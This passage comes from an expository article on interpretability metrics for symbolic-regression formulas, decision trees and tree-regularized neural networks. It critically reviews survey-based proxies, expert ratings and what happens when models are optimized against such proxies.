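where $\mu$ is the predicted time, $\sigma$ is the uncertainty and $\kappa$ was set to 1. Suppose the prediction is 20 seconds for tree A, with an uncertainty of 2, and 24 seconds for tree B, with an uncertainty of 9. The values are 18 and 15, so people see tree B. It will probably be slower, but it has a better chance of being much faster than anything tested so far.

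The participants were graduate students and postdocs in machine learning, seven for the census data and nine for the mushroom data. In each of ten rounds, they saw one tree and worked out its output for eight cases. They then took two more quizzes on the trees that scored best on ready-made proxies.

### Different proxies for different datasets

Response times fell over the ten rounds on both datasets and ended up close to those for the trees that scored best on the ready-made proxies. The search settled on a tree with the fewest nodes and the shortest paths for the mushroom data, and one that used the fewest inputs for the census data. It had no access to these counts. Lage and colleagues take this as a sign that different notions of interpretability matter to people on different datasets.

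This is weak evidence. None of the differences in response time was statistically significant. Each dataset had only one search with people, which tested only ten trees, so a different starting tree might have led to a different proxy. The two groups also weren't identical, since one had seven people and the other nine, so differences between the people may explain some of the difference between the datasets.

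Practice could also explain part of the fall in response times. Lage and colleagues had one person take the same quiz ten times, and that person got only about two seconds faster, a small change compared with the fall in the experiments. But one person's result is weak evidence of how much other people speed up with practice.

Their simulations are more convincing on a narrower point, that optimising the wrong proxy can lead to a model that is far from the best. They compared four proxies: average path length, the average number of different inputs on a path, the total number of nodes and the total number of inputs used. The model that scored best on one proxy sometimes ranked very poorly on another. The simulations involved no people, so they can't show which proxy is right.

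In another simulation, computing the right proxy on a few inputs often led to a better model than computing the wrong proxy on 1,000. Lage and colleagues conclude that asking people about a few examples may be better than computing a poor proxy exactly. However, the simulated answers were exact for each input, whereas people's response times vary a great deal.

In a pilot study on Amazon Mechanical Turk, 33 people took 31.6 seconds on average for a tree with medium-length paths, and 24 other people took 30.9 seconds for a tree with long paths. Judging by the standard errors, the study could reliably detect only differences of at least seven or eight seconds. A full search with samples of that size would have cost about $1,000, so Lage and colleagues switched to a small group who took every quiz. They recommend testing the people who will use the models, who are likely to know the task better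 and be more patient.

Lage and colleagues also designed a version for neural networks but tested it only in simulation. This version fits a small decision tree that imitates the network around one input, and people would work out the tree's output. If nearly all the nearby inputs get the same output, the tree has nothing to separate, and the method gives that input the best possible score. That score makes sense for someone who only wants to know whether a small change to the input would alter the decision, but it would badly mislead someone who wants to follow the network's calculation.

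### Formulas larger than any in the survey

Testing people during every search is expensive, so most researchers will want to reuse an existing metric, such as the one learned from the survey. But Virgolin and colleagues limited the formulas in the survey to a depth of 4, and a tree of that depth has at most 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 symbols. In their own search, they allowed formulas of up to 100 symbols and ruled out anything larger as definitely not interpretable.

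A sum of 50 variables comes just under that limit, with 99 symbols and 49 operations. Its score is

$$79.1-0.2\times99-0.5\times49=34.8.$$

A group with about 52% correct answers and a mean confidence of 3 out of 4 would get that label. No respondent saw a formula close to that long, so no answer supports the prediction.

| Arithmetic formula | Symbols | Operations | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One variable | 1 | 0 | 78.9 |
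| Largest possible in the survey | 31 | 15 | 65.4 |
| Sum of 50 variables | 99 | 49 | 34.8 |

The survey data could cover at most the first 13.5 points of this decline, and the other 30.6 points come from extending a straight line. There may be little data even for the 31-symbol formula, because Virgolin and colleagues dropped every combination of counts with fewer than ten answers, and large formulas have many possible combinations.

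The true decline could be faster or slower, and it probably depends on the question. Few people would add 50 numbers correctly in their heads. But if one of the 50 variables moves within an interval and the rest stay fixed, anyone can see that the sum is bounded and always defined, just as with three variables.

Within the survey's limits, $\sin(\cos\sqrt{x_1})+\cos(\sin\sqrt{x_2})$ has only nine symbols but scores 35.4 if we count nested pairs, almost the same as the sum of 50 variables. The straight line can even produce impossible values, such as −2.6 by the same count for ten nested functions, as in $\sin(\cos(\sin(\dots)))$. The label can't fall below 0 because it is a product of two shares.

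Size mattered less in practice than these examples suggest, because the search usually produced short formulas. On a dataset on aircraft-wing noise, for example, the median formula near the accurate end of the trade-off front had 13 symbols.

The operations are a bigger concern, because Virgolin and colleagues let the search use exponentials and logarithms, which the survey had not included. On one dataset the search could also use any of 57 variables, while the survey's formulas had at most four. So the first time anyone used the metric in a search, it was scoring kinds of formula that the survey had not covered.

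The weights treat an exponential exactly like a cosine. Both are hard to calculate by hand, but $e^x$ always rises with $x$ and is never negative, so many questions about its behaviour are much easier to answer than for a cosine. A new survey that included exponentials could show how much this difference matters.

### Using the survey formula for decision trees

Trees raise a further difficulty because someone has to decide how to count their parts. *Evolutionary Learning of Interpretable Decision Trees* (Custode and Iacca, 2023) presents a method that builds decision trees for reinforcement learning. Nadizar and colleagues report that Custode and Iacca adopted the survey formula in their work on such trees.

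The loan tree shows how much the counting method matters. Written as a formula, it has three comparisons (each with a variable and a constant), three "if" operations that choose a branch, and four outputs. That makes 16 symbols and six operations.

By the survey's definition, comparisons and "if" operations are non-arithmetic. All six then incur that penalty, and the tree has five nested pairs:

$$79.1-0.2\times16-0.5\times6-3.4\times6-4.5\times5=30.0.$$

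Virgolin and colleagues may have meant the penalty to apply to functions like sines and square roots. Without the last two penalties, the score is 72.9.

By the first count, the loan tree is less interpretable than the sum of 50 variables. That can't be right for most questions, because a reader can find the tree's output in a few seconds. The second count is more believable only because we already know that the tree is easy to read. The survey's answers don't support either count.

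Researchers in reinforcement learning can directly test how well people understand their models. In *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), 15 participants saw a decision tree, a decision list and a simple neural network that each balanced a pole on a moving cart. The participants predicted what each model would do in five situations and then rated how interpretable and usable it was. This design can compare three particular models, but estimating new weights for the survey formula would require many trees that differed in size and nesting, and therefore many more answers.

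### An expert judges formulas about COVID-19

The people in these studies were mostly students, researchers and online workers. Doctors and scientists may judge models differently because they know what the inputs mean. Lage and colleagues cite Lavrač (1999), who described a case where doctors preferred longer decision trees to shorter ones.

In a 2022 competition, an expert judged formulas about her own subject. The organisers ran it on SRBench, a standard benchmark for symbolic regression that had measured interpretability on real data only by formula size. *SRBench++* (De Franca, Virgolin and colleagues, 2024) describes the results. *ERBench* (2026), a benchmark for equation-discovery methods, credits that paper with introducing expert ratings of interpretability.

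Each method produced formulas to predict COVID-19 cases, hospitalisations and deaths in New York State two weeks ahead. The data covered August 2020 to April 2022 and included vaccinations, mask mandates and school closures. One of the paper's co-authors, an infectious disease specialist, rated from 1 to 5 how far she agreed with the statement "I trust this model".

The organisers had good reasons to expect that an expert's trust would not simply follow size. In the competition's rules, SRBench gives the example of two medical formulas. One contains the body mass index, and the other contains

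$$\arctan\left(\frac{\log\sqrt{\text{age}}}{\text{height}}\right).$$

An expert might prefer the first even if it is longer, because the body mass index means something to a doctor.

The survey formula would also favour the body mass index. Written as weight / (height × height), it has five symbols and two arithmetic operations, and scores 77.1. The expression with the arctangent has six symbols and scores 61.2 or 56.7, depending on how we count nesting. But any metric based only on a formula's structure would give the body mass index the same score as height / (weight × weight), which means nothing to a doctor.

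De Franca and colleagues published only one score for each method, which combined accuracy, simplicity and trust, so their results can't show whether the expert's ratings varied with size.

| Method | Combined score |
|---|---|
| uDSR | 5.75 |
| QLattice | 5.21 |
| geneticengine | 4.99 |
| Operon | 4.80 |
| Bingo | 4.66 |
| pySR | 4.17 |
| PS-Tree | 3.15 |
| E2ET | 2.72 |

The combined score is a harmonic mean, presumably of the methods' ranks, since several values are too high for a mean that includes an accuracy of at most 1. For three ranks $a$, $s$ and $t$, with 8 the best, it is

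$$\frac{3}{1/a+1/s+1/t}.$$

A method that ranks 8th on accuracy, 8th on simplicity and 4th on trust gets a combined score of 6, and so does a method that ranks 8th on accuracy, 4th on simplicity and 8th on trust. The combined score doesn't show that the expert would have put the second method at the top and the first in the middle.

Separate ratings would still have been hard to interpret, because the expert could see each formula's simplicity score, its accuracy, plots of its predictions and the name of the method that produced it while she rated it. If her trust had varied with a formula's size, the displayed simplicity score might have been the reason. A better test would hide that score and the method's name, and check whether several experts agreed.

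De Franca and colleagues describe other problems with expert ratings. The expert first had to decide what interpretability meant to her. She also rated the formulas one at a time, because comparing them in pairs would have taken far longer, with 84 comparisons for eight methods and three quantities to predict. Her ratings apply only to those formulas, so researchers who improve a method would have to ask her to rate the new results.

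The simplicity score also rests on an untested assumption about long formulas. If $s$ is the number of symbols after simplification, the score is $-\log_5 s$, rounded to one decimal place. Going from 5 symbols to 25 lowers the score by 1, and so does going from 25 to 125. The survey formula deducts the same amount for every extra term in a sum, so the two measures differ in how much they penalize adding terms to an already long formula. A logarithm may well fit long formulas better, because one more term hardly changes the task, but choosing between the measures requires survey answers about such formulas.

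De Franca and colleagues acknowledge that size is a crude measure. Their example is three nested functions, $f(g(h(x)))$, which have fewer symbols than $f(x)+h(x)\times g(x)$ but can be harder to reason about. The survey formula also gives the nested expression a lower interpretability score, 57.6 points against 64.8, if we count nested pairs. This isn't independent support, because Virgolin helped write both papers.

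### Language models as stand-in readers

A language model could cheaply answer thousands of survey questions about long formulas, exponentials or trees. Its answers could replace people's only if the same models are hard for it as for people. A high score would not show this. Today's strongest language models would probably answer nearly all of the 2020 questions correctly, so their accuracy would hardly differ between an easy formula and a hard one.

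Researchers could instead use a weaker language model, or ask a strong one to estimate what share of people would answer correctly. To test this, they could give the model the same questions as the 2020 survey, pool its answers into the same 73 groups and use the survey's published answers to check whether the model's hardest groups were also the hardest for people. They should also test how well formula size and the survey formula predict people's answers, because a stand-in that did no better than a simple count would add little.

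The test should also allow for noise in the survey's labels, because even a second human survey would not reproduce the first exactly. The original data are public, so a language model might have seen them during training, and a fair test would need some new formulas and new human answers. Those answers should come from the intended readers, because a language model that matches students on sums and cosines may not match doctors on formulas about their patients.

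## What happens when models are trained to score well?

A metric can be fairly accurate for a random sample of formulas and still be a bad goal for a search. When a researcher only scores existing formulas, the metric overrates some and underrates others, and these errors partly cancel out. But a search keeps the formulas with the best scores, so it tends to keep the ones that the metric overrates, and it finds more of these as it tries more candidates.

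For example, the survey formula gives 75.3 points to a sum of five variables and also to

$$\frac{x_1}{x_2+\frac{x_3}{x_4+x_5}},$$

because both have nine symbols and four arithmetic operations. Yet the fraction is much harder to understand. To say whether its output stays bounded, a reader has to work out when either denominator could be zero. If a random sample contains few fractions like this, the mistake barely affects the metric's average error. But if nested fractions happen to fit a dataset well, they could fill the whole trade-off front, because the survey formula has no penalty for nesting them.

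### Optimizing the survey formula instead of size

Virgolin and colleagues tested the survey formula as a training goal in the 2020 paper that introduced it. One genetic programming search minimized error and the survey formula's penalty, and another minimized error and the size of the evolved formula. They used 13 datasets, five synthetic and eight real, and ran each search 50 times per dataset. Each run used a random 80% of the data to evolve formulas, 10% to select the trade-off front and 10% to test it.

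The table gives median results for data on heating buildings, the Boston housing data and a synthetic problem called Vladislavleva 4. Each pair of numbers gives the result for the search guided by the survey formula, then the result for the search guided by size. The 5% point is near the accurate end of the front, and the 50% point is in the middle. Always predicting the average would give an error of about 1. The penalty is the number of points the survey formula deducts, so lower is better.

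| Dataset | Point on the front | Test error | Penalty | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heating | 5% | 0.085 / 0.132 | 6.0 / 14.5 | 13 / 8 |
| Heating | 25% | 0.087 / 0.141 | 4.7 / 13.5 | 11 / 7 |
| Heating | 50% | 0.098 / 0.162 | 2.9 / 8.4 | 7 / 5 |
| Housing | 5% | 0.287 / 0.338 | 4.7 / 7.4 | 9 / 4 |
| Housing | 50% | 0.332 / 0.355 | 2.0 / 1.3 | 5 / 3 |
| Vladislavleva 4 | 5% | 0.536 / 0.563 | 13.9 / 18.1 | 9 / 8 |
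| Vladislavleva 4 | 50% | 0.719 / 0.684 | 10.5 / 12.0 | 6 / 5 |

The search guided by the survey formula had a significantly lower test error on 9 of the 13 datasets at the 5% point, including the heating data, and on 7 at the 25% point. (The paper's text gives the total as 12 datasets, but its table lists 13.) The differences on the housing data were not significant after correcting for the number of tests.

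On the Vladislavleva problem there was no significant gain, and the search guided by size had the lower error in the middle of the front. That search also had the lower error there on a yacht dataset, at 0.018 against 0.024. On another synthetic problem, neither search did noticeably better than always predicting the average.

Comparing the searches at the same point on the front favours the one guided by the survey formula, because the formulas it found there were usually longer, and longer formulas can fit more complicated patterns. But length can't explain the whole difference. In the middle of the heating front, the search guided by the survey formula found formulas with a median of 7 symbols and a median error of 0.098. Near the accurate end, the search guided by size found formulas with a median of 8 symbols and a median error of 0.132. Although these are medians over many runs, they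 suggest that the search guided by size often missed formulas that were both shorter and more accurate than its own.

### Why accuracy improved

Virgolin and colleagues say they had no reason to expect this, since they hadn't designed the survey formula to improve accuracy. They attribute it to the survey formula keeping the population of formulas more diverse. If two formulas both have seven symbols, a search guided by size treats them as equally simple, so the less accurate one drops off the front. If the more accurate one contains a sine and the other only arithmetic, the survey formula gives them different penalties and both can stay. The search then has more varied formulas to recombine and is less likely to get stuck early. The survey formula also usually produced larger fronts, with a median of nine formulas against two on the yacht data, although both medians were five on the heating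 data.

Results from the 2021 study of personal metrics fit this explanation. In that study, Virgolin and colleagues added a rule that gives the lowest priority to any formula whose outputs duplicate another's. With this rule, the survey formula and size led to almost equally accurate formulas on the housing data. Their average test errors differed by less than 0.8 at each of the four points reported, and each had the lower error at two of them. On the same scale, the 2020 gap near the accurate end was about 4.3. The 2021 search also used smaller populations, shorter formulas and different operations, so the new rule may not be the only reason the gap narrowed.

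If diversity explains the gain in accuracy, the gain is no evidence that the survey formula measures interpretability. A metric with the same four counts and random weights would also give different scores to formulas of equal size, and it might improve accuracy just as much. Running the search with random weights would test this, but the 2020 paper doesn't include that comparison.

### Judging the results by eye

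No outside readers judged the formulas in the 2020 paper. Virgolin and colleagues inspected examples themselves and concluded that the most complex formulas from the search guided by the survey were at least as easy to interpret as those from the other search. For the heating data, the most accurate formula from one run guided by size was

$$e^{e^{\sin x_5}}-\bigl((\sin(\cos x_4)+x_1)-x_7\bigr),$$

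and the most accurate one from a run guided by the survey formula was

$$0.017\times\bigl((x_1\times x_3)+((x_3+x_7)+(1.89\div(x_5\div 1.617)))\bigr).$$

The first has 12 symbols and scores 42.2 on the survey formula, however we count nesting. The second has 15 symbols and scores 72.6. Most readers would probably find the second easier, because it contains only arithmetic.

Virgolin and colleagues acknowledge that the formulas may look better simply because the survey formula takes non-arithmetic operations into account and size doesn't. They agree that size is a simplistic baseline, but say it was the only one they found being used specifically to promote interpretability. A rule of thumb that counted each sine or exponential as ten symbols might have led to similar formulas without a survey.

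The median penalties also suggest that the search often avoided these operations altogether. In the middle of the heating front, the median penalty is 2.9, exactly the penalty for a seven-symbol formula that contains only arithmetic. Such formulas may suit most readers, but if heating demand rises and falls with the seasons, a single cosine could be the clearest way to describe it.

The blind comparisons in the 2021 study are inconclusive because every pair included a formula from the student's own run. Nobody directly compared formulas guided by the survey with formulas guided by size. Researchers could make this comparison fairly simply by taking equally accurate formulas from the two searches and asking new readers the same kinds of questions as in the survey. About 300 answers per search, far fewer than the 2020 survey collected, would usually be enough to detect a difference between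 70% and 80% correct.

### Redundant terms

The survey formula and size both depend on how a formula is written, so the same function can get different scores. One formula that a student's run produced in 2021 was

$$\frac{x_{12}}{x_{12}}(x_{12}+x_{12}-x_5).$$

The fraction equals 1, so the expression simplifies to $2x_{12}-x_5$. The long version scores 75.3 and the short one 77.1, although a reader can cancel the fraction at a glance.

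Other redundancies are easier to miss. Another formula from that study contains $\max(2.5,\,x_8+x_9+x_5-x_8-x_2)$, where the two $x_8$ terms cancel. A reader who overlooks this may think that $x_8$ affects this part of the calculation. The housing data include a variable related to race, so such a mistake could matter a great deal to someone checking a model for discrimination.

Both studies also used *linear scaling*, in which the program multiplies each formula by the best constant and adds another before measuring its error. One formula near the simple end of a front was $\frac{x_{12}}{-2.75}\times(-0.25)$, which gives the same predictions after scaling as $x_{12}$ alone. The scaling constants don't count towards the score, but a reader needs them to calculate a house price. The program had also standardized every input by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, so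 a reader starting from the original data would have to do the same.

In 2020, Virgolin and colleagues tried to simplify formulas during the search with SymPy, a Python library for algebra, but the running time became unmanageable. In 2021, they gave two more reasons for not simplifying formulas. Simplified formulas might be harder for evolution to improve, and if the program simplified only the version on the screen, students would be judging a formula whose features differed from those given to the network.

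Simplifying the finished formulas had mixed effects. For the three datasets in the table, Virgolin and colleagues report that the survey formula's penalty improved by an average ratio of 1.08, or 1.17 for the most complex formulas. Size didn't improve on average (a ratio of 1.00 in both cases). One of the published housing formulas shows how the two measures can come apart:

$$(\cos x_6+x_{13})-(x_6-\cos x_6)=x_{13}+2\cos x_6-x_6.$$

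The simplified version has eight symbols instead of nine, but the penalty falls from 11.1 to 7.0 (counting nested pairs) because it has one cosine instead of two.

Simplification can also make the survey score worse. Few readers would prefer $x\times x\times x\times x$ to $x^4$, which has three symbols instead of seven, but the shorter version scores 74.6 or lower, compared with 76.2 for the longer one, because a power is a non-arithmetic operation.

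An apparent simplification can change the function. One published formula for the Vladislavleva problem contains $\exp(\log(\sin x_5))$, which is almost exactly $|\sin x_5|$ because the program takes the absolute value of a number before taking its logarithm. A reader who cancels the exponential and the logarithm will get $\sin x_5$, which has the wrong sign half the time, and neither metric includes a penalty for that.

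### Neural networks trained to resemble small trees

Researchers have also optimized complexity measures for neural networks. In the 2017 work on average path length, Wu and colleagues trained networks to minimize

$$\sum_n \text{loss}(y_n,\hat y_n)+\lambda\,\Omega(W).$$

The first part measures the network's prediction errors. $\Omega(W)$ is the average path length of a decision tree that imitates a network with weights $W$, and $\lambda$ sets how much short paths matter. The method is called *tree regularization*.

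Standard training adjusts each weight according to how a tiny change in it would affect the total, but fitting a tree doesn't provide that information. Wu and colleagues therefore trained a second, smaller network to estimate the path length from the first network's weights. Training then minimizes an estimate of a proxy, so errors in either the estimate or the proxy can distort the result.

They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a network ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. On an artificial task, their networks reached an AUC of nearly 0.9 with an average path length of 10. Networks trained with common penalties on the size of the weights needed paths of over 25 to do as well. On data about patients with sepsis, at path lengths between 2 and 10, their networks had an AUC 0.05 to 0.1 higher than networks trained with those penalties.

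As expected, networks trained to have short paths had shorter paths than networks trained for something else. The more informative result is that they stayed accurate. But the short paths belong to the tree, and the tree and the network gave the same prediction for only 81% to 93% of test cases, depending on the task. Agreement was lowest for predicting deaths in hospital, where the tree's prediction differed from the network's in about one case in five.

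The only evidence from people is comments by clinicians. A sepsis expert found it sensible that one tree used measures of breathing to predict the need for a ventilator. He also noticed that another tree predicted high mortality for some young patients with no organ failure. The trees helped him question the models, but nobody tested whether he could predict the networks' outputs, or whether he would have done worse with trees from ordinary training.

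*Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization* (Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues, 2019) describes one way this penalty can go wrong. A network can shorten the average path by giving the same prediction to a group of cases. Suppose 90 moderately ill patients each need four questions and 10 severely ill patients each need 14, for an average of five. If the network gives all the severely ill patients the same prediction, one question may be enough for them, which would lower the average to 3.7. This would cut the penalty by about a quarter but make the model useless for the severely ill patients.

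Their solution is to divide the cases into groups that make sense to an expert, measure the average path length in each and penalize only the longest. If two groups have average paths of 8 and 6, for example, cutting the second to 1 doesn't reduce the penalty. In an artificial test with five groups, this method gave 93.1% accuracy with an average path of 8.2, compared with 84.5% and 6.3 for a single penalty on all cases.

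Trees can also have redundant branches, which all end in the same answer and lengthen the path without changing any prediction. Wu and colleagues pruned these branches before measuring the path length. This was practical during training, unlike the simplification of formulas in 2020.

An intensive care doctor reviewed nine of the resulting trees. He found the division into groups helpful, but asked whether oxygen could appear higher in the tree for ventilation so that he could see its effect more clearly. Average path length does not measure whether the questions come in an order that makes sense to a doctor.

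### Testing people after the optimization

Later work often checks its success with another calculation. *Deep Trees for (Un)structured Data* (2024) trains trees whose predictions can combine many leaves, and adds a penalty to concentrate each prediction on a few of them. It then measures that concentration to see whether the penalty worked. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) separates formal properties such as concentration, which researchers can check without human participants, from claims that a person can predict a model's behaviour on new inputs, which user studies can prove wrong.

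Some researchers use a second model in place of people to evaluate explanations. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) trains such a model to predict the outputs of the model being explained, with the help of the explanations. It uses the gain in accuracy to estimate how useful the explanations are to people, citing earlier evidence that the two are correlated.

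However, *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that language models can bypass the explanations in such tests. If a language model can work out the answer from the input alone, its accuracy may be high even when the explanation is useless. Measuring the gain in accuracy over a model given no explanation helps. But a correlation found among ordinary explanations could still no longer hold once developers select explanations for their high scores, just as the survey formula could fail on a front full of nested fractions.

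Studies that optimize whole models for a proxy and then test the resulting models with people are hard to find, even from 2025 and 2026. The 2025 study of logic puzzles came close, but it optimized explanations of single steps rather than whole models. For formulas, the most relevant test is still the 2024 study by Nadizar and colleagues. On average, its participants preferred formulas optimized for ready-made metrics to formulas optimized for a metric learned from their own answers.
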